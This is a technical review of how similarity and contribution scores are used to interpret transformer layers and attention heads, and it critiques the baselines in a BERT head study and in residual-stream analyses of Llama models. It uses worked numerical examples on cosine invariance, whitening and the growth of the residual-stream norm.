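Halevi and colleagues collected the distances between similar tokens in layer 11 across 20,000 texts. The average distance was below 50 for every head except head 8, and they describe the other heads as tending toward short distances.

Two positions chosen at random from a text of 128 tokens are (128 + 1)/3 = 43 places apart on average, with a median of 38, so an average below 50 is not evidence that a head is biased toward short distances. Short distances are more common because the text has 127 pairs of direct neighbours, 126 pairs two places apart, and so on down to a single pair 127 places apart. The counts for random pairs therefore fall in a straight line as distance increases, and a falling histogram is not evidence of a bias either. To show one, a head's median has to be well below 38, or its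 histogram has to fall much more steeply than that line. The comparison between layers is more reliable, because the chance level is the same for all of them and layer 6 clearly departs from it while layer 1 hardly does.

For head 8, the average distance between paired tokens is 50 places or more. The study attributes this to the head matching identical tokens across the whole text, but identical tokens scattered evenly would be only about 43 places apart on average. The position of the token that appears most often in the head's pairs may also matter. In the text about airports, the study lists eight pairs for head 8, and five of them include the word "airport" at position 109. Randomly chosen partners would be 49 places from that position on average, compared with about 32 for a token in the middle of the text and 64 for one at either end. A single prominent token near the edge of a text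 can therefore produce a long average distance.

The second claim about layer 11 is that heads prefer pairs within the same sentence. Halevi and colleagues find that the heads exceed the chance level of 33% and conclude that the preference is learned rather than statistical.

The figure of 33% is right for three sentences of equal length. The chance that two random tokens share a sentence is the sum of the squared shares of the text that the sentences take up, roughly, and unequal lengths raise it. With sentences of 20, 30 and 78 tokens, counting pairs exactly gives

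$$\frac{20 \cdot 19 + 30 \cdot 29 + 78 \cdot 77}{128 \cdot 127} = \frac{7256}{16256} \approx 45\%$$

The chance level can also be lower. It is 27% for the text about airports, which has sentences of 24, 50, 20 and 29 tokens, followed by three words of a fifth. So one fixed baseline for 20,000 texts is too high for some and too low for others. Calculating the level for each text would take a few lines of code.

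A preference for nearby tokens has a much larger effect. In the airport text, 72% of pairs ten places apart lie within one sentence, as do 41% of pairs twenty places apart. A head that favored tokens about ten places away, regardless of full stops, would more than double the 33% baseline. To separate the two explanations, one could take only pairs exactly ten places apart and compare those within a sentence with those that have a full stop between them. If the first group still had a larger share of high-similarity pairs, the sentence boundary itself would matter. The blocks in the matrix for layer 11 give some reason to expect that result, but the percentages reported so far don't establish it.

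### Repeated tokens

Some heads in layer 11 mostly pair a token with another occurrence of the same token, while others mostly pair different tokens. Halevi and colleagues found that restricting the count to pairs within one sentence made little difference to this pattern. Their lists for the airport text illustrate it:

| Head | Pairs listed | Same token twice | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 2 | police–police, police–policing, major–minor |
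| 7 | 18 | 0 | war–government, central–1974, government–act |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | airport–airport, in–in, from–to |

Only about 1% of all pairs in this text consist of the same token twice. The researchers picked these heads as good examples, so the lists can't be used to estimate rates, but four out of eight is so far above 1% that it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is probably the best supported of the study's findings about heads.

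How the heads produce these pairs is less clear. Two occurrences of "airport" enter BERT with the same embedding, apart from the position, and often have similar neighbours. If a head gives most of its weight to the token it is updating, it will write similar vectors for both occurrences without comparing them. Saying that a head "recognises" a repetition suggests that one occurrence affects how the head treats the other.

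Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, provide a way to tell these possibilities apart. They average a head's attention from each vocabulary entry to every other over a large body of text, use this average to predict the head's usual output for a given token in a given context, and subtract the prediction from the actual output. The remainder has two parts, one from unusual attention weights and one from value vectors that the context has altered. When they sorted heads by the size of the remainder, heads that earlier research had linked to learning from examples in the prompt ranked near the top, so the remainder seems to capture computation that depends on the particular text.

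The method was developed for left-to-right models, from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and would need some adaptation for BERT. Here, one would subtract the head's usual output for "airport" from its output at each of the two occurrences, then take the dot product of the two remainders. If head 8 still paired the occurrences, it would be responding to something in this text and not only to the word.

### Does each head choose its own token?

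In each text, most of a head's strong pairs tend to include one particular token, and this token tends to differ between heads. Halevi and colleagues counted these tokens for the 12 heads of a layer in 1,000 texts and concluded that the attention mechanism tends to assign a specific token to each head.

A long vector would produce the first half of this finding. "Airport" was in both selected pairs of the small example because its vector was long. A real head with one output much longer than the rest will show the same star-shaped pattern, with that token at the centre, provided the other vectors don't point away from it. Repeating the count with cosine similarity would show how much of the pattern remains. The pattern also varies in strength. In the list for head 7, the most frequent token, "1974", occurs in 7 of the 18 pairs.

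Chance explains much of the second half. Choosing one of 128 positions independently at random for each of 12 heads would give 11.5 different positions on average. Counting repeated words as one token lowers this to roughly 11 in the airport text. So finding 10 or 11 different favourites would not be evidence that the heads are assigned to different tokens. A much lower number would mean that several heads share a favourite. The data can show only that the heads do not all converge on one token, which is a weaker claim than assignment.

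*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared heads by their weights, multiplying each head's value matrix by its slice of the output projection and measuring how similar the resulting matrices were between heads. Apart from one pair of heads in the same layer, the similarities were about as low as those between random matrices. Unrelated heads differ by default, so only a resemblance between two heads needs special explanation.

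### Similarity with a baseline and an intervention

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) combine the same kind of measurement with a baseline and changes to the model to investigate how Llama 2-7B puts together words that reach it in pieces. They artificially split words that are normally a single token. For example, they split "folder" and "food" into pieces starting with "fo". To measure how well the model reassembles a word, they compare the vector at its last piece, late in the model, with the vector for the unsplit word. The cosine similarity is 0.94 for "folder" but only 0.51 for "food".

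They then looked at the attention output of the second layer at the last piece. Across 6,254 pairs of words with the same first piece, the average cosine was 0.95. This looks impressive until one compares it with words that have different first pieces, which reach 0.74. For the three heads that matter most in this task, the contrast is much sharper:

| Vector compared | Same first piece | Different first piece |
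|---|---|---|
| Whole attention output | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Head 24 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| Head 28 | 0.83 | 0.23 |

These heads write nearly the same vector whenever the first piece is the same, and quite different vectors otherwise. The high similarity therefore comes from the shared first piece and not from a direction the heads write for every input, which we could not tell without the right-hand column.

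Busigin and Pinter also took the attention output for a word that the model had put together well and copied it into the run for a word that had failed. If the two words shared the first piece, this closed just 1% of the gap between failure and success, as expected when the two vectors are almost identical. If the first pieces differed, as with "poor" and "error", it closed 53%, and the model built the vector for "poor" in the run for "error". So later layers do use the output of these heads. Busigin and Pinter's cosines compare the same position in two inputs, whereas a context similarity matrix compares two positions in one input. The same test could still be run on BERT, by replacing the output of head 8 for one occurrence of "airport" with its output for another and checking whether BERT still recovers the hidden words nearby.

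Halevi and colleagues describe one trained BERT model without intervening in it, and they do not score how well any layer or head has learned. They compare layers of the trained network, not stages of training, although they write of learning that progresses through the layers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that attention can strengthen a direction its inputs already share even in an untrained network, so some of the similarity could exist before training. Halevi and colleagues' study does provide a well-defined table for each head that takes little compute to produce, a clear difference between layers in the distance at which outputs are similar, and a few heads in layer 11 that merit closer tests.

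They acknowledge several of these limits. They want the method tried on other architectures, including encoder-decoder translation systems, and think a measure of signal against noise is still needed. Nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

*Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026) scores each head in a smaller BERT, a six-layer version trained on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. It keeps the first five layers and the attention part of the sixth fixed, trains a classifier on the 768 numbers that the sixth layer's 12 heads produce together, and measures how accurately each head recovers hidden tokens. The heads share the task, and correlations between their outputs raise the average accuracy further. Computing context similarity matrices for those 12 heads would show whether the heads with the most distinctive patterns also recover the most tokens.

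## Choosing coordinates and baselines for a similarity score

Halevi and colleagues calculate their context similarity matrix from head outputs before the output projection. Dot products and cosines fail the invariance test there, because someone could edit the weights to change every entry of the matrix without changing any of BERT's predictions.

### One head, several similarities

Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, which means that another matrix $M^{-1}$ undoes it. Multiply a head's value matrix and value bias by $M$, and its slice of the output projection by the inverse:

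$$W_V' = W_V M, \qquad b_V' = b_V M, \qquad W_O^{h\prime} = M^{-1} W_O^h$$

The attention weights come from queries and keys, so they stay the same. Every head output changes from $o_i$ to $o_i M$, and the new projection reverses the change:

$$(o_i M)(M^{-1} W_O^h) = o_i W_O^h, \qquad (o_i M)\cdot(o_j M) = o_i\, M M^\top o_j^\top$$

The head's effect on the residual stream is identical (left equation), but the dot products before the projection generally change (right equation). They stay the same for every possible pair only if $MM^\top$ is the identity matrix, which makes $M$ a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

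Suppose two tokens have outputs (1,0) and (0,1), $M$ has rows (1,1) and (0,1), and the output projection has rows (2,1) and (1,2). The edit changes the projection's rows to (1,−1) and (1,2).

| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | (1,0) and (0,1) | (1,1) and (0,1) |
| Dot product | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.71 |
| After the projection | (2,1) and (1,2) | (2,1) and (1,2) |
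| Cosine after the projection | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Measuring after the output projection removes this freedom. The dot product becomes $o_i W_O^h (W_O^h)^\top o_j^\top$, so a researcher needs only one extra 64 × 64 matrix per head.

This symmetry is well known in research on neural network weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives it as a standard example, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product $W_V W_O$ can be identified from attention's output. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) compares it to gauge invariance, the physicists' term for a redundancy in how a theory describes a system. For attention without biases, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that the only such symmetries are an invertible matrix for each head's queries and keys, another for its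 values and outputs, and a reordering of the heads. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) explains that heads sharing one value matrix, as in some current models, must also share one $M$, and that rounding can break the exact equality when the weights are stored at low precision.

Each head of the smaller BERT has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free numbers in $M$. Rotations account for 2,016 of them, and the other 2,080 change the dot products. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that the redundant share of attention weights, including those for queries and keys, is one divided by twice the number of heads, or about 4% with 12 heads. That small share is enough to change the pattern of any head's similarity matrix.

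Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured this effect in trained networks by multiplying a hidden layer's vectors by an invertible matrix and applying the inverse in the classifier that followed. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, all predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs' vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In an image network, the average change was 0.05. In both networks, each input kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours by cosine. Cain did not test a transformer, and the size of the change depends on the matrix chosen.

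BERT's value bias also affects similarity scores, even after the output projection. Because attention weights sum to 1, the bias adds the same vector to every output of a head. Morrow shows that the model's behaviour depends only on the combined effect of the value biases and the output bias. We can therefore add any vector $c$ to a head's value bias and subtract $cW_O^h$ from the output bias without changing what the model does. With $c$ = (2,2), the outputs (1,0) and (0,1) become (3,2) and (2,3), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.92. Centring, which subtracts the head's average output from each of its outputs, cancels the shift.

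### Does training settle the coordinates?

One reply is that training favours some choices of $M$ over others. Most large models train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours small weights. If a value matrix and an output projection have one entry each, and their product has to be 4, the entries could be 4 and 1, whose squares sum to 17, or 2 and 2, whose squares sum to 8. Weight decay therefore pushes the two factors towards equal size.

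Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove a general version. If training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of squared weights, then wherever it comes to rest,

$$W_V^\top W_V = W_O^h (W_O^h)^\top$$

Once this equation holds, $M$ can vary only by a rotation, which preserves all dot products and cosines. The coordinates before the projection would then be fixed except for this rotation.

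The proof covers AdamW, the optimiser that most language models use, only under simplifying assumptions. In a two-layer model trained with AdamW, the difference between the two sides of the equation shrank towards zero, and it shrank faster with stronger weight decay. For Llama 2 7B, the researchers compared the diagonal entries of the two sides in the first head of each layer and found them mostly equal. They also compared two norms that coincide when the factors are balanced, and the values almost matched across all heads, so the reply is fairly strong for this model.

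It may not carry over to other models. Without weight decay, nothing corrects an imbalance. Morrow shows that under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference between $W_Q^\top W_Q$ and $W_K^\top W_K$ never changes, and the same algebra applies to values and outputs. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, reports that weight decay does not restore balance in practice. In Pythia 410M, an open language model, the norms of the query and key matrices drifted apart during training by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers. This is only indirect evidence about values and outputs.

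Kim also rescaled the paired matrices of a model with 123.8 million parameters, which changed its validation loss by less than 0.0001, and then trained it for 5,000 more steps. It finished with a perplexity of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for an unedited copy (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). A change of coordinates that doesn't affect a model's predictions can therefore greatly affect its further training. For any particular model, including the BERT that Halevi and colleagues used, researchers can calculate both sides of the equation for each head and compare them.

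Even with perfect balance, the dot products before and after the projection would differ. The product $W_V W_O^h$ splits into independent directions, each with a strength $s$. In balanced coordinates, the dot product before the projection weights each direction by $s$, and the dot product after it weights them by $s^2$. If two directions have strengths 3 and 1, the stronger one counts three times as much as the weaker one before the projection and nine times as much after it. The measurement after the projection is better for studying what a head adds to the stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) likewise takes the product of the two matrices as the canonical description of what a head writes.

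### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream allows far fewer changes of coordinates, because a normalisation step comes between the stream and each layer. Stretching some directions more than others changes the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, though a rotation preserves it. RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which rules out most rotations too, because they would mix entries that have different gains.

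Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if no two entries of the stream have the same gains throughout an RMSNorm model, the only rotations that can preserve the model's output are those that reorder the entries and flip their signs. For example, the vector (3,4) may become (4,−3) if every matrix connected to the stream changes to match. Sweeney checked the gains of five public models, including Llama 3.2 1B, and found no two entries that shared all of them. Merging the gains into the matrices that read the normalised vectors restores the full set of rotations.

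Fewer changes of coordinates leave BERT's outputs unchanged. Its LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, and flipping only some of the signs would alter that mean, so the only changes left are reordering the entries and flipping all the signs at once. Merging the gains into the next matrix does not add more options. BERT normalises after each addition, so the multiplied vector goes both into the next part and directly into the next addition, where there is no matrix to absorb the gains. When Sweeney reordered the entries in BERT, its output scores changed by about 0.00002 at most, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, another LayerNorm model, changed the scores by as much as 105.8.

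All the permitted changes preserve norms, dot products and cosines, so similarities between residual stream vectors are more reliable than similarities between raw head outputs. Norms and dot products are slightly less reliable than cosines. In a Llama-type model, doubling everything that the embeddings and layers write to the stream doubles every norm but leaves cosines unchanged, and RMSNorm then cancels the doubling almost exactly. Claims about single entries, such as "entry 17 is unusually large", apply only to one particular copy of the weights.

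The cosine also depends on whether one measures before or after the normalisation gains. The stream vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) have a cosine of 0. With gains of 3 and 1, the layer receives (3,1) and (3,−1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Merging the gains into the next matrix returns the normalised vectors to (1,1) and (1,−1) and the cosine to 0, although the model's outputs don't change. In a Llama-type model, it is safer to measure the stream itself.

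### When all vectors point roughly the same way

A cosine can stay the same under every permitted change of coordinates and still be uninformative. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), Ethayarajh found in 2019 that vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and an older model called ELMo become increasingly anisotropic in the upper layers, meaning that they point in some directions more than others, and that even unrelated items have high cosines. Two years later, Timkey and van Schijndel pointed out a related problem, that a few dimensions dominate the cosine.

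Both problems appear in this example, with invented vectors for four tokens:

- "river" (1, 1, 13) and "bank" (1, 1, 7)
- "police" (−1, −1, 13) and "airport" (−1, −1, 7)

The entries in the first two places separate the landscape words from the airport words. The third entry is large for every token and divides them differently. We can compare the tokens as they are, after centring (subtracting the average vector, here (0, 0, 10)), and after standardising, which also divides each entry by its standard deviation, here 1, 1 and 3:

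| Pair | Raw cosine | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| river–bank | 0.996 | −0.64 | 0.33 |
| river–police | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.33 |
| river–airport | 0.95 | −1 | −1 |

The raw cosines are all above 0.9 because all the vectors share a large third entry. Centring removes what they share, but the third entry still varies more than the others, so "river" now has its highest cosine with "police". Standardising gives each entry equal influence, and "river" is again most similar to "bank".

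Standardising corrects a misleading result in the middle column if later layers ignore the third entry, but it hides something important if they rely on that entry. The table doesn't show which is true, so a researcher would have to change the third entry and see whether the model's predictions change.

Standardising head outputs before the projection has another weakness. It treats each of the 64 entries as a meaningful unit, but an edit with $M$ can mix them freely, so even a rotation changes the standardised cosines. Whitening avoids this by centring the vectors and multiplying them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Cain describes whitening as one way of choosing coordinates. After whitening, the dot product of two centred outputs is $o_i \Sigma^{-1} o_j^\top$, in which any $M$ cancels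 out.

However, whitening gives directions with almost no variance, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as the strongest ones. It also needs many more vectors than dimensions. With 65 tokens and 64 dimensions, it normally puts all tokens at the same distance from each other, whatever the text. Researchers should therefore estimate $\Sigma$ from many texts, because one text of 128 tokens is too little, and do the same for the averages and standard deviations in the simpler methods.

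### What an untrained network already shows

Random weights can produce high similarities too. Attention averages value vectors, and the averages resemble each other more than the original vectors do. Suppose any two value vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2. If two tokens each attend equally to two source tokens, with none in common, the dot product of their outputs is still 0.2, but the squared length of each output falls from 1 to 0.6, so their cosine rises to 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. With ten source tokens each, the cosine is 0.71.

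Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, derive a formula for this effect in networks with random weights and very long inputs. If $\rho$ is the average cosine between tokens before attention and $Y$ is the sum of a token's squared attention weights, averaged over tokens, then the average cosine afterwards is

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)\,Y + \rho}$$

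$Y$ is 0.5 when attention is split equally between two tokens and 0.1 when it is split equally among ten, which matches the values above. When the initial query and key weights are small, attention is nearly uniform, so $Y$ approaches 0 and the cosine approaches 1. The skip connection counteracts this by adding each token's own vector back to the attention output.

The researchers extended the calculation to complete layers and compared its predictions with an untrained BERT run on children's stories. The average cosine at each layer closely matched the prediction. With weak skip connections, it rose towards 1 with depth. If a trained model's tokens grow more alike with depth, its architecture may therefore be the cause, so the fair comparison is with the same layer of an untrained copy.

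*Part 1*, the first post in a LessWrong series on token clusters, makes a comparison of this kind. It covers seven trained models: BERT, four sizes of GPT-2, and two versions of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that applies the same layer repeatedly. The main measure is the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9. This share reached almost 1 in the smaller ALBERT and 0.87 to 0.97 in the smallest GPT-2 on long texts. It stayed below about 0.3 in the larger ALBERT, even after 48 passes through its layer. According to the post, a copy of the smaller ALBERT with random weights did not form clusters, so the clustering is learned.

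This fits the theory, since strong skip connections can keep the cosines in an untrained network well below 1. But the control is a single random model, and it can't serve as a baseline for GPT-2 or BERT. A threshold of 0.9 would also miss a rise in the average cosine from 0.1 to 0.6, and a high share of pairs above 0.9 does not prove that clusters exist. All six pairs in the example with "river" and "airport" pass that threshold, because the post's measure, like the raw column, does not subtract the average vector. The post also describes all its models as using RMSNorm, but they use LayerNorm. The difference matters for the GPT-2 models because they normalise the input to each part. LayerNorm subtracts each vector's own mean, which changes the cosines, so the reported values are not exactly those of the vectors that the layers receive.

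An untrained network is only one possible baseline. Others keep the trained weights and change the text, and each isolates a different source of similarity:

| Compare with | What stays the same | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from two different texts, at the same positions | Directions that all vectors share, effects of position | Something specific to the text |
| The same text with its words shuffled | The vocabulary of the text | Word order |
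| The same architecture with random weights | Averaging by attention, skip connections, normalisation | Training |

Suppose neighbouring tokens in a layer have an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.57 in shuffled text and 0.50 for tokens from different texts. Most of the 0.62 is then common to the whole layer, and shuffling the words removes only 0.05. Part of that 0.05 could arise because shuffled text is unlike anything in the model's training data.

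### The debate over cosine similarity

Much of the recent argument about cosine similarity goes back to Steck and colleagues, who studied recommendation systems and showed that training on dot products can leave the scale of each dimension undetermined, so the same predictions are compatible with many different cosines. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts this finding but attributes the problem to training with dot products and then scoring with cosines. If training forces all vectors to have length 1, this ambiguity disappears, and one minus the cosine equals half the squared distance between two vectors.

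That defence works for models that produce sentence embeddings under such a constraint, but it doesn't help much inside a transformer, where training usually doesn't fix the length of head outputs and never scores them by cosine. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) instead proposes rewriting the computation in terms of quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

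Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proposes replacing cosine with a score called recos, which divides the dot product of two vectors by the largest value it could reach if their entries were reordered. Recos is 1 whenever the entries of both vectors have the same ranking from smallest to largest, so (1,2,3) and (1,2,9) have a recos of 1, although their cosine is 0.92. Across 11 embedding models, recos agreed better than cosine with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are.

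Recos has a drawback as a measure of what layers do because it depends on the vectors' individual entries. The vectors (1,2,5) and (−2,−1,5) have a recos of 1. Flipping the sign of the first entry in both, which an RMSNorm model permits, lowers recos to 21/30 = 0.7 but leaves the cosine unchanged. Better agreement with human ratings is a good reason to use a score in a search engine, but it is not evidence that the score reflects the model's computation.

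*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* keeps the cosine but calibrates it by converting each model's values to a scale based on human ratings. It cites a review that warns against using one model's threshold for another. The same warning applies between layers, since a cosine of 0.8 could be exceptional in layer 1 and below average in layer 11. But this kind of calibration preserves the order of the pairs, so it could not fix a case like the centred column above, where the order itself is in doubt.

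### Reporting a similarity score

Anyone who publishes a similarity score for a layer or head should state or do the following:

- Say exactly where the vectors come from: which layer, before or after the output projection, before or after normalisation, and with or without biases.
- Give the norms next to the cosines, and the number of pairs behind every average.
- Name any centring, standardising or whitening, and the texts used to estimate the averages and variances.
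- Report the same score for tokens from different texts, for shuffled text and for several untrained copies of the model.
- Justify any threshold separately for each model and layer.
- Edit the weights with a random $M$, confirm that the predictions stay the same, and calculate the score again. If it moves by more than rounding error, it describes the coordinates as well as the head.

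## Measuring what a layer adds, and testing the number by removing the layer

Similarity scores compare tokens at a single depth. To measure the work of one layer, we can instead follow one token and compare its residual stream before and after that layer. In a Llama-type model, the difference is the layer's contribution, written here as $u_l$:

$$u_l = h_{l+1} - h_l = a_l + m_l$$

### The size and direction of a contribution

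Researchers usually calculate three numbers from the contribution. The relative norm $r_l$ gives its size compared with the stream, and the cosine $c_l$ shows whether it points along the stream or against it. The cosine relevance score $s_l$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output:

$$r_l = \frac{\|u_l\|}{\|h_l\|}, \qquad c_l = \cos(u_l, h_l), \qquad s_l = 1 - \cos(h_l, h_{l+1})$$

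Many researchers take a low relevance score to mean that a layer is unimportant. Here are two contributions of the same size, each added to the stream (3,4):

| Contribution | Relative norm | Cosine with the stream | New stream | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.2 | −1 | (2.4, 3.2) | 0 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | (2.2, 4.6) | 0.02 |

The first contribution shortens the stream from 5 to 4 without turning it, so it scores 0. The second turns the stream by 11 degrees and scores about 0.02. The first still affects how far later contributions turn the stream. RMSNorm removes the change in length from the next layer's input, but if that layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the shortened stream turns by 14 degrees instead of 11.

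The score follows from the other two numbers:

$$s_l = 1 - \frac{1 + r_l c_l}{\sqrt{1 + 2 r_l c_l + r_l^2}} \approx \frac{r_l^2\,(1 - c_l^2)}{2}$$

The approximation holds when $r_l$ is small. The score then depends only on the part of the contribution at right angles to the stream, and is proportional to the square of that part's length. Halving a contribution therefore cuts its score to about a quarter.

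A single token can distort the average of these numbers over a text. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the norm of the first token in Llama 3.1 8B peaks at about 310 times the usual size. In a text of 100 tokens, that one vector would account for three quarters of the average norm. Calculating $r_l$ for each token before averaging solves the problem in later layers, but not in the layer that writes the enormous vector, because the first token's ratio is also very large there. Reporting medians or leaving out the first token is safer.

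### How a growing stream changes the numbers

If contributions are unrelated and equal in size, the stream's norm grows with the square root of their number. A later layer would then have to write a vector about as long as the stream to overwrite it, according to *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025). Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, note that the stream grows faster when contributions point partly along it, as they tend to do early in training. The norm can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The contributions would have to keep pointing against the stream to prevent growth.

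Growth lowers both the relative norm and the relevance score, but the score falls much faster. As the number of unrelated additions of equal length rises from 4 to 100, the relative norm falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the relevance score from 0.11 to 0.005.

Training could make up for this by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay discourages it. Figliolia and Millidge describe a second obstacle. Normalisation removes the length of each token's stream from the layer's input, so the layer can match its output to that length on average, but not for each token.

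Accumulation also makes the streams entering neighbouring layers similar. Csordás and colleagues found cosines close to 1 between these streams in Llama 3.1 70B and attributed this to anisotropy, but the arithmetic above gives a cosine of 0.995 after 100 additions without any anisotropy.

Gahtan and colleagues extend this argument to a whole model. Their "effective depth" summarises how similar all the layers' streams are in one number, from 1 if they are all the same to $L$ if they are all unrelated. They prove that, even if no layer's contribution resembles any other's, the number is only

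$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

The reference value for effective depth is 1.94 in a model with 32 layers, so an effective depth below 2 does not mean that 30 layers are idle. Fifteen of the 16 language models measured fell below the reference value, mostly by 20% to 44%. Correlations between the layers' contributions largely explain the gap.

### Llama 3.1 70B, layer by layer

Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B made smaller contributions than those in the first. The relative norm stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

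This curve differs in both halves from the smooth decline of an untrained model. In the first half, the later layers add enough to keep up with the growing stream. The sudden drop comes where the untrained curve is nearly flat, so the stream's growth alone does not explain the drop.

The cosine between contribution and stream changes at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine of zero as writing a new feature, a negative one as erasing features, and a positive one as strengthening existing features. The cosine is close to zero in the first layer, which they take as a sign that this layer mainly gathers context from neighbouring tokens. It is then mostly positive for a while, largely negative for the rest of the first half, and abruptly turns positive near the middle.

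They attach two caveats to this interpretation. First, models probably store more features than their vectors have entries (called superposition), so the directions of different features overlap and the simple interpretation may not hold. Second, a layer can erase and write at the same time. If a layer adds (−0.6, −0.8, 0.5) to (3, 4, 0), the cosine between the two vectors is −0.89, which reflects the erasing but not the new third entry. The small example above suggests another problem. If each entry of (3, 4) stands for a feature, then adding (−0.8, 0.6) weakens one feature and strengthens the other, yet the cosine of 0 would count as writing something new.

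The skipping experiments are more informative because they change the model. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

Here $\bar{u}_l$ is the contribution in the second run. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. Since nearly all layers still matter for the current word, the late layers seem to be necessary but largely independent of one another.

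To separate a layer's effect on the current prediction from its effect on later ones, they chose a position in the text, skipped the layer only for tokens up to that position, and measured the effect only on tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half now made almost no difference to later computation on those tokens, except for a few layers at the top. This fits the finding that skipping late layers barely affects predictions at later positions.

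A third measurement uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream in the middle of the model. The resulting predictions begin to approach the final ones at about the same depth. From there on, the difference between the two sets of probabilities falls sharply, and the five most likely words increasingly match. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the probabilities for the next word.

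Later layers didn't matter more for harder problems either. The researchers averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's effect on later tokens, so the average would rise if later layers mattered more. It stayed about the same for maths problems of different difficulty and for questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples at each level.

The main experiments used only ten problems from GSM8K. Csordás and colleagues chose mathematics because earlier studies had found it especially sensitive to changes in the layers, so the results may not carry over to ordinary text. They also recorded the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, reasoning that some layers may be needed only rarely. A single token in one problem is therefore enough to make a layer look important, and the claim that nearly all layers matter for the current word depends on using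 the largest effect.

Most other models they tested behaved similarly, including the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. In the Qwen 3 models, however, the contributions of later layers declined less. Qwen 3 32B was a clear exception. It used all of its layers and relied less on the early ones than on the late ones. Its early layers barely built on each other's results from earlier tokens, and a single layer appeared to collect most of that information.

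*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) repeated several of these measurements on models of different sizes. The cosine again went from positive to negative to positive, and the last sign change came at a similar fraction of total depth. Larger models therefore have more layers after that change. The paper calls these layers "ineffective" because they don't help combine features, but the evidence from Llama suggests they may still be needed to predict the next word.

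### Is the growing norm a defect?

In 2025, Sun and colleagues called the weak contribution of late layers the "curse of depth". *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that the stream grows rapidly in models that normalise before each part. In this view the growth is a defect, because late layers take as much computation to run as early ones but can change the result less.

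Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$:

$$h_l' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_l)$$

This slows the growth of the stream, but it doesn't necessarily give late layers more influence. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling concentrates computation in earlier layers instead of making better use of later ones. A rough calculation suggests this happens because the scaling shrinks a late layer's output more than it shrinks the stream. If a smaller input makes a layer's output smaller by the same factor, which is approximately true before training, layer 101 writes a vector of length 0.1. The stream is then about 2.3 long, so the relative norm is 0.04, compared with 0.1 without the scaling.

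Figliolia and Millidge also see the growth as a structural problem, but they change the addition itself. Their design removes the part of each layer's output that points along the stream, so a layer cannot produce a contribution like (−0.6, −0.8) in the first example. It then sets the size of the rest relative to the stream, so a layer's influence no longer depends on the stream's length. In their experiments, this evened out the contributions across depth and lowered the training loss, most of all in the deepest models. The streams of comparable standard models were up to 120 times longer.

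*LayerRoPE*, published in October 2026, argues the opposite, that the growth reflects a code for depth. Its evidence is how the MLP's normalisation gains change with depth in most of the 16 models examined. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP gains increase from layer to layer, and their direction moves along an arc of about 143 degrees in a two-dimensional projection. About 99% of the entries follow nearly the same upward curve, and a few outliers produce the change in direction. The attention gains show no clear pattern.

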